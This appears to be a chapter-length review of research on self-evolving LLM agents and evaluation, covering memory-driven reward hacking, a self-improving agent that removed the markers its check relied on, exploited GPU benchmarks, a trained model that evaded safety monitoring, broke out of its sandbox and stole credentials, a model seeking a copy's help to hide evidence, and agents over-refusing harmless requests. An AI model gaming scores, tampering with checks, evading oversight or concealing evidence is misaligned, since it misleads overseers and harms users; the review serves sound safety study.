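*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual cycle. When a task arrives, the software searches its memory for similar tasks, often by turning each description into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. It puts the closest few records into the prompt as examples. After the agent finishes, the software decides whether to store the new attempt.

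Xiong and colleagues found that when a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output usually resembled the stored output too. This helps if the stored output was right, but if it was wrong, the agent tends to repeat the error. The software may then store the repeated error as an example for later tasks.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, write one step of this kind of learning as

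θ′ = f(θ, τ, r).

Here θ stands for the components of the agent that can change, which are its language model, memory, tools and workflow. The trajectory τ is the sequence of situations and actions in one task, r is the feedback, and f is the rule that produces the new components θ′. An agent that rewrites its own code changes several of these components. If only the memory changes, f may just add τ and r to it.

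A memory can change an agent's behaviour much faster than training can, because a stored case may be one of only three or four examples in the prompt. In training, one heart reaction among a million messages barely changes the model's parameters.

*Feedback Loops with LLMs Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) gave an early account of the danger. *In-context reward hacking* happens through the text in a model's prompt while the model is in use. In the paper's example, an agent tasked with increasing engagement with its social-media posts looks up its earlier posts and revises them to attract more reactions. The posts become more engaging but also more toxic. The effect grew with the number of feedback rounds, so a test with a single round could miss it. Neither better prompts nor larger models solved the problem. The models tested are now long out of date, but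 later work has found similar behaviour in newer ones.

### Refunds for good ratings

Shao and colleagues describe a customer-service agent that offers refunds nobody has asked for, because its memory links refunds with good ratings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 customers can't get their $60 headphones to connect. Instructions solve the problem for 80 of them, who rate the agent 4 out of 5. The other 20 have faulty headphones, get a refund and rate the agent 5. The average rating is 4.2, and the refunds cost $1,200.

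The memory now holds 20 refunds with perfect ratings and 80 sets of instructions with slightly lower ones. An agent that copies the best-rated cases will offer everyone a refund. If every customer then gives a 5, the average rating rises to 5 and the cost to $6,000, although 80 of them needed only instructions. Refunds were the right response to faulty headphones, but an entry that records only "refund, 5 stars" doesn't show that the headphones were faulty.

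Shao and colleagues call this *deployment-time reward hacking*. To test for it, they wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each paired a history of actions and feedback with a new request where the action that had succeeded before would harm the user or the company. In one medical case, past patients had responded well to reassurance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and breathing exercises to someone who had been shot.

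The researchers tested seven leading models of the time, including Claude Sonnet 4. All seven made harmful choices in more than 60% of cases, with GPT-5 having the lowest rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. No model made a harmful choice without the histories in memory, so the histories caused the failures. But the researchers wrote those histories, so the test doesn't measure how often an agent would build up such a misleading record on its own.

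A 100-round interactive version comes closer to answering that. An agent running on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct dealt with simulated customers and stored the results, and the researchers gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Its logs record that between rounds 50 and 60 it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. This fits the idea that a single entry can change an agent's behaviour, though deleting the entry and rerunning the agent would be a more direct test.

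### Repeating and spreading an exploit

Newer models also repeat tricks that have worked. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) used a version of the word-guessing game Wordle in which a model could cheat by finding the hidden solution. Each model played 20 series of ten games, with a memory that lasted through each series. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often needed several games to discover the trick, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. Two other models never used it. A memory that contains an easy way to win is enough to explain this repetition, though the paper calls hacking "addictive".

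A shared memory can also spread an exploit from one agent to another. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), two agents, the first of which already exploited a flaw in the scoring, solved the same coding tasks separately. They then recorded their solutions and scores where the second agent could consult them. The second agent copied the exploit most often when it ran on Qwen3-235B or Claude Opus 4.7, and less often on the newer Claude Opus 5.

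### Whether agents use the lessons they store

Some agents store full records of past attempts, while others store short lessons drawn from them. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use this material by damaging it and checking whether performance changed. They shuffled the steps in full records or substituted records of unrelated tasks, and replaced lessons with irrelevant text or meaningless symbols. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all much newer than most of those in Shao and colleagues' study.

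Damaging the full records usually reduced performance, except on factual questions that models could often answer from their training. Damaging the lessons mostly made little difference. Removing the lessons from ReasoningBank, a system that stores only lessons, lowered its success rate on web tasks, but replacing them with symbols such as "%$#&" barely lowered it. A higher success rate therefore doesn't prove that an agent has learned from the content of its lessons.

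Lessons can also do harm. ReasoningBank's agent solved some tasks without lessons but failed them with lessons. Some lessons distracted it from the user's goal. Others led it to rely on wrong assumptions about how a page worked, or to stop before checking the result. With Qwen3-32B, distraction accounted for 62% to 79% of these failures, depending on the website.

### Harmless experience can reduce caution

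An agent's record of past tasks can make it less safe even if every task was harmless. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models experience of harmless tasks only, then tested them on harmful requests. All seven became more likely to carry out the requests. In one web test with a memory that kept growing, the rate at which GPT-4o did so rose from 37% to 51%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 17% to 22%.

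The researchers attribute this to the records, which consist of examples of getting things done, with few refusals. To check that longer prompts weren't responsible, they removed the experience and lengthened the instructions by the same amount, and the rates returned to 38% and 17%. They conclude that the content of the experience is to blame. The experiment with meaningless symbols is a reason to test this further, because their control removed the whole block of experience and so can't show whether nonsense in the same place would also have made the agents more willing to act.

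Some of the increase reflects greater competence rather than less caution. In household tasks, the researchers inspected responses that had changed from safe to unsafe. They attributed 18% to 39% of these changes, depending on the model, mainly to better formatting. In these cases, the model had previously failed to produce a usable answer and learned how to from the stored examples.

Shao and colleagues saw a larger drop in the refusal rate of a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. After the agent had stored strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. It produced working harmful code for 20.6% of requests, up from 0.6%.

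Storing refusals alongside actions makes agents safer, but Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that it also makes them refuse harmless requests. The agent imitates refusals as readily as actions, without reliably learning when each is appropriate.

### Users who reward bad advice

Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, combined a misleading memory with misleading feedback. Their agents answered questions about subjects such as health and money, using a memory that mixed sound and unsound advice. After each of three rounds, the software stored the agent's answer. In some runs, it also stored the reaction of a simulated user who praised risky shortcuts and criticised caution. Another model then judged whether each answer was harmful, which included failing to warn about a risk. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results show the effect of each change:

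| Condition | Harmful in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 27% | 32% | 21% |
| Memory, no user feedback | 67% | 55% | 55% |
| Memory and biased feedback | 66% | 72% | 80% |
| The same, with a safety prompt | 42% | 49% | 66% |
| The same, with tools to check and correct memories | 19% | 23% | 30% |

The misleading memory caused most of the harm in the first round, and the biased feedback then added to it. A prompt telling the agent to be critical of its memory helped less as the feedback accumulated. The last row shows the best result, but the agent in that row could also search the web, so the improvement doesn't come from editing the memory alone.

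A second set of tests, in which agents used tools such as email, gives weaker evidence that memory causes unsafe behaviour. Qwen3-32B behaved unsafely in 89% of third-round cases both with the memory and without it. The newest OpenAI model in the study was GPT-5, so these rates may not apply to current models.

### When a growing memory is worse than none

Even honest feedback doesn't make it safe to store everything. Xiong and colleagues tested several storage rules on an agent that answers questions about hospital records by writing code. It ran mostly on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024:

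| Storage rule | Records at the end | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original 100 correct examples | 100 | 16.9% |
| Add every attempt | 2,411 | 13.0% |
| Add attempts that a language model approves | 1,881 | 31.4% |
| Add only attempts that match the known answer | 1,012 | 38.9% |
| The same, but delete little-used and unhelpful records | 248 | 42.9% |

Adding every attempt gave worse results than never adding any, because the memory filled up with wrong answers. The last two rules did best, but they relied on known answers, which stood in for a careful human reviewer. When a language model was the reviewer, deleting records with poor results reduced accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1% on one task, which involved identifying network attacks.

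That deletion rule removes a record once the agent has used it a minimum number of times and the average score of those attempts is too low. It would never remove the refund record, because refunds keep earning top ratings. Pruning by results will keep other bad advice that scores well for the same reason.

In *Hippo*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a similar decline with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much more recent model. They ran agents through a sequence of 450 coding tasks. Two memory systems that kept accumulating lessons improved results at first, but eventually led to worse results than having no memory. Song and colleagues suggest that new entries crowded out useful old ones, and that the agent kept retrieving wrong lessons.

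Hippo, the paper's own system, attempts each learning task eight times. A judge model picks out attempts that failed or succeeded through faulty reasoning. Another model compares the eight attempts and writes a lesson that includes when to apply it. The software then checks the new lesson against similar ones, discards duplicates and replaces outdated advice. After 400 tasks, Hippo solved 86% of the first 50 tasks and 82% of 50 unseen ones, beating the better of the two accumulating systems by 24 and 22 percentage points. It held 83 lessons, while the other two held 270 and 665. When Hippo could only add lessons, its scores were 14 and 16 points lower.

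The agent did worse on web tasks when the system had more freedom to edit. It succeeded 64.2% of the time without memory, 72.9% with Hippo, and 54.6% with a version that could repeatedly rewrite old lessons.

The judge matters because a correct answer can come from a bad method. On some web tasks, the official scorer accepted "N/A" even when the agent had not finished searching. When the software had only success or failure labels, it stored these attempts as successes and the agent repeated them. Replacing the judge with these labels lowered success rates by 1.8 to 8.5 points, depending on the website.

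Song and colleagues also argue that any learning system should beat retrying the task. On four of the websites, the agent without memory solved 73.6% of tasks at least once in eight attempts, while Hippo's average success rate per attempt was 71.8%. Retrying therefore solves about as many tasks, but it is useful only if someone can tell which of the eight attempts worked.

A memory built from accurate results can still go out of date. *From Player to Master* (2026) describes a system that keeps notes on its opponents in repeated games and waits for evidence before revising them. Waiting prevents one unusual game from changing the notes too much, but it also leaves them outdated when an opponent deliberately changes tactics. Even then, the system did substantially better than one without memory.

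### Warnings and outside supervision

The easiest fix is to tell the agent that its memories are for reference only and that it must decide for itself. In Shao and colleagues' reward-hacking cases, this cut the average rate of harmful choices from 71.8% to 51.4%. It also raised the coding agent's refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

*ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested continuous supervision instead. It used small Qwen models that train their own parameters on problems they generate. A separate language model reviewed the problems, reasoning and results, and the software added the reviewer's criticism to later prompts. The trained models then took Shao and colleagues' test of memory-based reward hacking. One 8-billion-parameter model resisted the misleading history in 61% of cases before self-training, but in only 34% after self-training without supervision.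 Fixed safety instructions during training raised the figure to 44%, and supervision raised it to 73%.

The benefit varied widely. A 3-billion-parameter coding model resisted in 58.5% of cases with or without supervision. The test had only about 40 cases, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. The experiment changed the models' training, not the contents of their memories. It suggests that supervision can make a model less likely to copy a misleading record, but the record would still need correcting.

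## Self-improving systems that can affect their own score

An agent that copies old refunds changes what it does next while its software stays the same. Some systems rewrite their own software, try the new version on test tasks and use its score to decide whether to keep it. If the new version can also change how the tests measure success, its score may rise even though it does the tasks no better.

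### Propose, test and keep

In *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026) set out this loop formally. A *harness* is the software around a language model, including its prompts, memory, tools and control code. In round k, the current harness Hₖ₋₁ attempts a batch of tasks Bₖ, and the results determine the next harness:

Hₖ = Update(Hₖ₋₁, Bₖ).

The update identifies what went wrong, proposes changes to the harness, tests them and keeps any that pass. If none passes, the harness stays the same. The language model's parameters don't change.

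The loop can keep a change without anyone explaining why it works, so it can find improvements that its designers would have missed. But it can also keep a version that scored well by luck. Suppose a system produces 80 versions that would each solve 20% of tasks in the long run, and tests each on 60 tasks. The best score will be about 20 out of 60, or 33%, even though nothing has improved.

To guard against luck, Wei and colleagues derive a stricter rule. Each round uses new test tasks that played no part in creating the candidates, and a candidate must beat the current version by more than

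√(2 ln(KT/δ)/m),

where K is the number of candidates per round, T the number of rounds, m the number of new tasks per round and δ the permitted chance of ever admitting a version that is no better than its predecessor. With one candidate in each of 80 rounds, 200 tasks per round and δ = 5%, the required margin is 27 percentage points. Reducing it to five points takes about 5,900 new tasks every round. The formula is cautious because it covers the worst case, but it explains why developers are tempted to reuse tests. Wei and colleagues warn that keeping reused tests secret doesn't restore the guarantee, because earlier results on those tests have already influenced which versions survive.

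Testing on new tasks doesn't protect against a system that changes its own scoring, because a version that marks every answer correct will get a perfect score on any task. Wei and colleagues exclude this by definition, since their candidates may not modify the final assessment, which includes the scoring, the verification of outcomes and the records that determine the result, but a real system has to enforce that rule in its code.

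The system can end up keeping such a change even if it is rarely proposed. If one proposal in 200 disables the scoring, the chance of at least one such proposal is 33% over 80 rounds and 92% over 500. The version that disables the scoring then has a perfect score, which no properly scored version can beat.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine improved itself

The Gödel machine is Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof, which is impossible in practice, with tests on coding tasks. Their system starts with one simple coding agent, which has a tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. It then repeats these steps:

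1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions. High scores raise a version's chance of selection, and having many children already lowers it.
2. A language model examines the parent's test logs and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, producing a child.
4. The child attempts 10 tasks. If it still works, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest candidates go on to a set of 200.
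5. The child joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

Keeping weaker versions is a form of exploration. In one run, two ancestors of the best version scored lower than their parents. A simpler system that always built on its latest version did worse, and so did one in which the original agent wrote every change.

After 80 iterations, which took about two weeks, the best version solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, where agents fix faults in real Python projects, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The full benchmark gives the better estimate. Luck could explain the difference, since an agent that solves 30.7% of tasks will typically score six or seven points above or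 below that on a sample of 50.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the best versions under conditions that had played no part in selecting them:

| Version and test | Original agent | Improved agent |
|---|---|---|
| Developed on SWE-bench, run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Developed on SWE-bench, run with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Developed on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
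| Developed on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The language model differs in the first two rows, and the benchmark differs in the last two. A trick that exploits a flaw in one benchmark shouldn't help much on another, so the third row is good evidence of real improvement. The last gain is small enough that chance could explain much of it. The agent's changes also look useful. It learned to replace part of a file instead of overwriting all of it, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

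### A perfect score for not inventing tool use

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed the system's goal to finding a version of the agent that prevented the model they used, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from making up tool use. When its prompt became very long, the model sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and its result instead of using the tool. It could report that all the tests had passed when it had run none of them.

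The agent's software put special markers in its log whenever it really used a tool. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each version attempted three coding tasks. On each task, it earned one point if it invented no tool use, and a second if it also used tools every time the software called the model.

In a run of 150 iterations, version 96 averaged 1.67 out of 2 points without gaming the test. Its lineage had tried measures such as deleting a claimed tool result when the software had no record of the call. Version 114, only two modifications away from the original agent, averaged the full 2 points. It had removed the markers that the check looked for, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model could no longer copy the markers, so the check found nothing, but the underlying problem remained.

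The change was reward tampering because it altered the evidence that the scorer relied on. The new code recorded tool calls in a different format, which its comments described as a switch to structured records. A reviewer in a hurry could mistake it for routine cleanup.

Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agent because gaming was more common when it could see them. The agent could still game the hidden check, which depended on markers produced by code the agent could edit. A rule that simply chose the highest score would have picked version 114. The archive preserved each code change, so the researchers could trace that version's perfect score to an edit to the code that produced the markers.

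### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

Three of the Darwin Gödel Machine's developers also worked at Sakana AI, which had run into a similar problem a few months earlier. In February 2025 the company presented its AI CUDA Engineer, which speeds up programs written with PyTorch, a common toolkit for neural networks. It rewrites the programs' operations as CUDA kernels, small programs for Nvidia's graphics chips, then repeatedly modifies the kernels to make them faster. The company claimed the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch code.

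A kernel that does nothing would be the fastest, so this kind of search depends entirely on its correctness check. Outsiders who tested the kernels could not confirm the claimed speed-ups. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user who inspected some of the code found a flaw in the evaluation. The system had sometimes avoided the correctness check by exploiting the way the evaluation handled memory.

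Sakana AI confirmed this within days. According to an update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), Sakana AI said that the system could also exploit flaws in the benchmark's tasks, and that the company had since made the evaluation harder to trick. The original figures therefore don't reliably show how much faster the kernels were, though some kernels may have been faster.

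A model that writes GPU code can score well without doing the work in several ways. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists some that have been seen on one GPU-code benchmark. The model may call an existing library routine instead of writing a kernel, or write a kernel that the program never runs. It may also write a kernel that does nothing, which can pass if the test reads a correct answer already in the same memory. The lab recommends checking whether a claimed speed is plausible. For example, if a chip needs at least 1 millisecond just to move the data, a time of 0.05 milliseconds means something is wrong with the test.

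A second benchmark can expose a false gain too. While the AI company Poolside was training its Laguna M.1 model, the model's score on the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark rose by 20% over a weekend to about 64%, enough for first place on the leaderboard. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* explains that the team suspected cheating because other benchmarks showed no such jump, and soon found the exploit. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* makes the same kind of comparison in its experiments, scoring agents' code on realistic tasks as well as on the easier-to-run measure that the agents are trying to improve. The comparison works only if the second test doesn't share the first one's flaw.

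### What models learn from tasks they can cheat on

The Darwin Gödel Machine changed only the software around a fixed model. When developers train the model itself on tasks with flawed scoring, it may learn to cheat and then cheat on other tasks too. Some researchers also fear that it will start to misbehave in ways unrelated to scores, which they call *emergent misalignment*.

Early evidence for this was mixed. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of reward hacking with one trained on honest examples. Neither model misbehaved on the main test. But a pattern of internal activity that the researchers associate with toxic characters was stronger in the model trained on reward hacking, and they treat this as a possible early warning.

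In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce a stronger result that Anthropic had reported in 2025. Because Anthropic's models and training tasks are private, they used four open models and programming problems with three known flaws in the scoring. In one set-up, they described the flaws in the prompt and asked the models not to exploit them, but all four learned to do so in most versions of the training. In another, the models learned about the flaws from some 70,000 artificial documents, such as invented news articles. Both Olmo models then learned to exploit the flaws, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

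Wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. Golechha and colleagues averaged the rates from six tests, and a small Olmo model had one of the worst averages, at 12.8%. This was mostly because it framed a colleague 65% of the time in one test. It averaged about 2.4% on the other five. When the researchers accidentally combined the two set-ups, the largest GPT-OSS model misbehaved less than it had before training.

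The effect of cheating is also hard to isolate in this experiment. Two models misbehaved more after studying the documents, before they had practised cheating. The small Olmo model also misbehaved slightly more after the same training with the flaws repaired, so cheating may not account for all of its 12.8% figure.

A larger experiment at Anthropic found more serious behaviour, but in a narrower set of situations. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew were hackable. In later tests, the model was willing to tamper with its own reward function and tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on building biological weapons. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials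 and attacked outside systems to get the answer key.

Yet the model seemed well behaved when there was no obvious grader and misbehaviour would not earn a high reward. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond its current task. An ordinary safety test that uses opinion questions or moral dilemmas could therefore miss the problem. OpenAI uses the term *reward-seeking* for behaviour that depends on what a model believes its grader will reward. Partly trained versions of several leading models already reason explicitly about what the grader will reward, without being prompted to.

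The model had never made unauthorised attacks before the Anthropic training began. This suggests that cheating in training caused the later attacks, but the later version had also had more training of every kind. The comparison used by Golechha and colleagues is a better way to separate the effect of cheating from that of extra training, because it repaired the flaws and kept the rest of the training the same. The attacks were also simulated, although one test reproduced the main features of a real attack in July 2026, when OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, concluded in August that the real attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked.

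### One model, 11 hours or 270

Cheating can also make it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to get information about hidden tests.

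The result depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks. It solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% (three out of five) if we leave out the five tasks it cheated on. None of these figures shows how many of those five it could have solved honestly, so METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, can underestimate what a model is able to do. But it gives the model no credit for solutions that a user couldn't use.

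METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend. That is reasonable, but the conclusion depends on those scores, and cheating could have affected some of them too. METR adds that how often a model cheats can depend on the prompts and the wording of the tasks, so the rate in these tests may not hold elsewhere.

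METR is somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly. OpenAI had monitored its internal use of the model, found incidents and shared them. It also avoids training against the model's written reasoning, to reduce the pressure on the model to hide its intentions. METR would be more worried if a future model showed far fewer problems, because training might have taught it to avoid detection. In some of the incidents OpenAI reported, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's text before publication, but METR did not change its conclusions as a result.

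### Anthropic's self-rated index

Self-improvement also happens on a larger scale at AI companies, where models help build their successors. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* puts the figure at less than 1% in February, while The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts it at 1% in March.

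The figures use a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the level that counts as leading, it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other records of its work, and used its own models to assign the ratings.

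These models are therefore rating work by other versions of Claude, which are building later models in the same family. Nobody has found that Claude gamed the index, and Anthropic presents it as a way to inform the public, governments and researchers, not as a reward for training. Without a reward for raising the figure, the models are under less pressure to distort it. But they could still make mistakes that favour Claude, such as giving it credit for decisions that staff made in conversation and never wrote down.

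Changing the rater could also look like progress. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, so at least 64% was at AL3. If a newer model rated one in ten of those AL3 tasks as AL4, the share that Claude leads would rise by about six percentage points with no change in the work. Errors of that size couldn't explain the whole increase since February, but they could easily distort a comparison between two consecutive months.

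Work records may still be better evidence than the staff survey Anthropic had used before, because they avoid some of the difficulties of asking people to estimate how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) criticised the company's earlier risk report for relying on that survey, which had problems in its sample size, framing and level of detail. People could check the automated ratings of the work records by rating a random sample of tasks from February and August without knowing which month each came from.

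## Finding out which outcomes the advice caused

Even with a scoring system that nobody can tamper with, the invented factory can't tell how many of its serviced machines would have lasted the month without service. It can estimate that number by leaving a few of the machines recommended for service unserviced, as long as it picks them at random.

### Withholding some services

Suppose the program recommends servicing all 100 worn machines every month, and a random draw takes five of them off the list. Over ten months, the mechanics carry out 950 services on worn machines and skip 50. The serviced machines succeed 760 times (80%) and the skipped ones 25 times (50%). Because the skipped machines were chosen at random, the two groups should otherwise be alike, and the 30-point difference estimates what servicing adds. With so few skipped services, the 95% confidence interval runs from about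 16 to 44 points, which is enough to show that servicing works but not to measure its effect precisely.

Each skipped service reduces the number of fault-free machines by 0.3 on average, so the whole experiment reduces it by 15. Skipping half the services would produce 50 skipped cases in a single month, with the same total reduction. The estimate would be slightly less precise, because fewer serviced machines would be available for comparison.

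The less good the advice does, the less harm the experiment does by withholding it, however high the reported success rate. If the program had been recommending services for healthy machines, skipping 50 services would have done no harm, and it would have shown that servicing contributed nothing to the reported 98% success rate.

This reasoning doesn't justify every experiment. It is unethical for a hospital to randomly withhold a treatment from patients who need it when it already has good evidence that the treatment saves lives, or to leave a lift with worn brakes in service. Withholding is easier to defend when experts doubt that the intervention helps, or when there isn't enough of it for everyone. A clinic with 50 places and 80 equally suitable patients can draw lots and use the 30 who miss out as a comparison group, while still filling every place. If everyone will eventually get the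 service, the operators can randomise who gets it first.

The mechanics may also ignore the draw and service some of the withheld machines. If they service ten typical machines out of the 50, the withheld group's success rate rises to 56%. The factory should still compare the groups as drawn, because moving those ten machines to the serviced group would again let the mechanics' choices determine who is in each group. The difference of about 24 points then measures the effect of recommending service rather than the effect of the service itself. If servicing one machine affects others, randomising individual machines isn't enough. Lyft's switchback experiments address this problem.

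### Counting rare choices more heavily

The comparison gets harder when different machines have different chances of a service. Suppose the factory gives the five services it frees each month to randomly chosen healthy machines. After ten months, the log contains:

| | Serviced | Not serviced |
|---|---|---|
| Worn machines | 760 successes out of 950 | 25 out of 50 |
| Healthy machines | 49 out of 50 | 931 out of 950 |
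| Raw success rate | 80.9% | 95.6% |
| Reweighted success rate | 89% | 74% |

The raw rates again make servicing look harmful, because most of the serviced machines are worn. *Inverse-probability weighting*, which EXP3 also uses, corrects this by dividing each result by the probability that the system would choose that option for that machine. A result from an option chosen 5% of the time counts 20 times, and one from an option chosen 95% of the time counts about 1.05 times. Among the unserviced machines, the 25 successes on worn machines therefore count as 500 and the 931 on healthy ones as 980. The estimated success rate without servicing is then 1,480 out of 2,000, or 74%.

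Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, apply this method to the logs of systems such as search engines and advertising platforms. They want to know how a new rule would have performed if it had made the decisions. In terms of successes, their estimate is

(1/n) × Σ result × (chance that the new rule picks the logged option) / (chance that the old rule picked it),

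where the sum covers all n logged cases. The same log can therefore evaluate rules that nobody has used. For a rule that services every worn machine and no healthy one, the estimate is (760 + 931)/0.95 out of 2,000, or 89%. This equals the figure for servicing every machine, so the factory can see that servicing the healthy ones adds nothing.

The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning it is right on average. Suppose a machine would succeed if left alone, and the system leaves it alone with probability p. The machine adds 1/p to the count with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is p × 1/p = 1. This holds whatever the value of p, but the system has to log the true probability when it makes the decision.

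This method makes the estimates noisy because a few results carry a lot of weight. One more success among the 50 unserviced worn machines would add 20 to the count. If the system chose an option once in 1,000 cases, a single success would put its estimated success rate at 100%, and a single failure would put it at zero. Swaminathan and Joachims point out that the variance has no upper limit.

A common remedy is to cap the weights, but this biases the estimates towards the options the old rule usually chose, because those it rarely chose look worse than they are. With a cap of 10, the 25 successes would count as 250, and the factory would conclude that unserviced worn machines succeed only 25% of the time. The estimated gain from servicing them would rise from 30 percentage points to 55.

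Noise is a bigger problem when a program chooses among many rules, because the best estimate may be highest only by chance. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each rule's estimate. Suppose one rule has an estimated success rate of 82% with a standard error of 2 points, and another has 86% with a standard error of 10. Subtracting one standard error leaves 80% and 76%, so the program picks the rule with the lower but more reliable estimate.

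They also describe a problem that resembles reward hacking. Suppose the log scores a failure as 1 and a success as 0, and a learner looks for the rule with the lowest estimated total. A rule that recommends only options missing from the log gets a total of 0, the same as a rule that never fails. The learner can find such a rule without any access to the scorer. Scoring a success as −1 and a failure as 0 fixes this, because missing results then count as failures.

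Weighting cannot recover the result of an option that the old rule never chose, because the log contains no result to multiply and the weight would be one divided by zero. Swaminathan and Joachims note that it is easy to construct such cases in which a learner never finds the best rule, however long the log becomes. As with the correction for police patrol records, some exploration is needed before the weighting can work.

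### Detecting a prediction's influence by adding noise

Withholding an intervention doesn't show whether a prediction has changed the data the model receives next. In *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013) give the example of a search engine that estimates how "newsy" each result is, partly from how often people click on it. If the engine promotes results with high scores, they get more clicks, which raise their scores further.

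A model's scores today will predict its scores tomorrow even if they don't affect its later inputs, because a newsy page usually stays newsy for a while. Switching the model off now and then would show whether there is a feedback loop, but other software may depend on the model. Wager and colleagues instead add a small random number to each prediction before the system uses it. That number is unrelated to anything else, so if it is correlated with the next prediction, the published prediction must have influenced the model's inputs.

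Suppose scores run from 0 to 100, and the engine randomly adds or subtracts 2 points. The next day, results that got the extra points score 1 point higher on average than those that lost them. The pushes differed by 4 points, so each point of prediction raises the next prediction by 0.25 points. The general formula for this influence is

β = covariance(next prediction, added noise) / variance(added noise).

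This is the β that Hardt's retraining formula depends on. An outside change, such as a busy news day, adds error to the estimate but doesn't bias it.

Smaller noise disturbs the service less but requires more data. The standard error of β is roughly the natural spread of the next predictions, divided by the spread of the noise and by √n. With a natural spread of 20 points, noise of 2 points and 10,000 cases, the standard error is 0.1, which leaves an estimate of 0.25 rather uncertain. Most of the natural spread is predictable from today's score. If accounting for that score reduces the spread to 5 points, the standard error falls to 0.025. Even with that reduction, a factory with 200 machines would have a standard error of about 0.18 after one round.

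Wager and colleagues ran a pilot on about 100,000 records from a classifier in use at a search engine. They added feedback to the historical data by raising certain inputs after positive predictions, simulated five periods, and recovered the approximate shape of the effect. The pilot shows that the method can find feedback the researchers added, but not whether the live classifier had any.

Engineers can use the method without knowing how predictions influence outcomes. But because it compares higher predictions with lower ones, it can't detect an effect that is the same for every prediction. For example, if operators log fewer faults simply because the factory has installed an advisory program, adding noise to the program's predictions won't reveal that effect. The value of β also doesn't show whether an influence is welcome, as it is when a hospital's warnings lead to effective treatment.

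### When an adviser's forecast decides what gets tested

An adviser paid for accuracy has a reason to influence which forecast the decision maker tests. Suppose the adviser knows that option X would succeed with probability 0.6 and option Y with probability 0.1, and reports a probability for each. The decision maker takes the option with the higher reported probability, observes the result, and scores the adviser by squared error, where lower is better.

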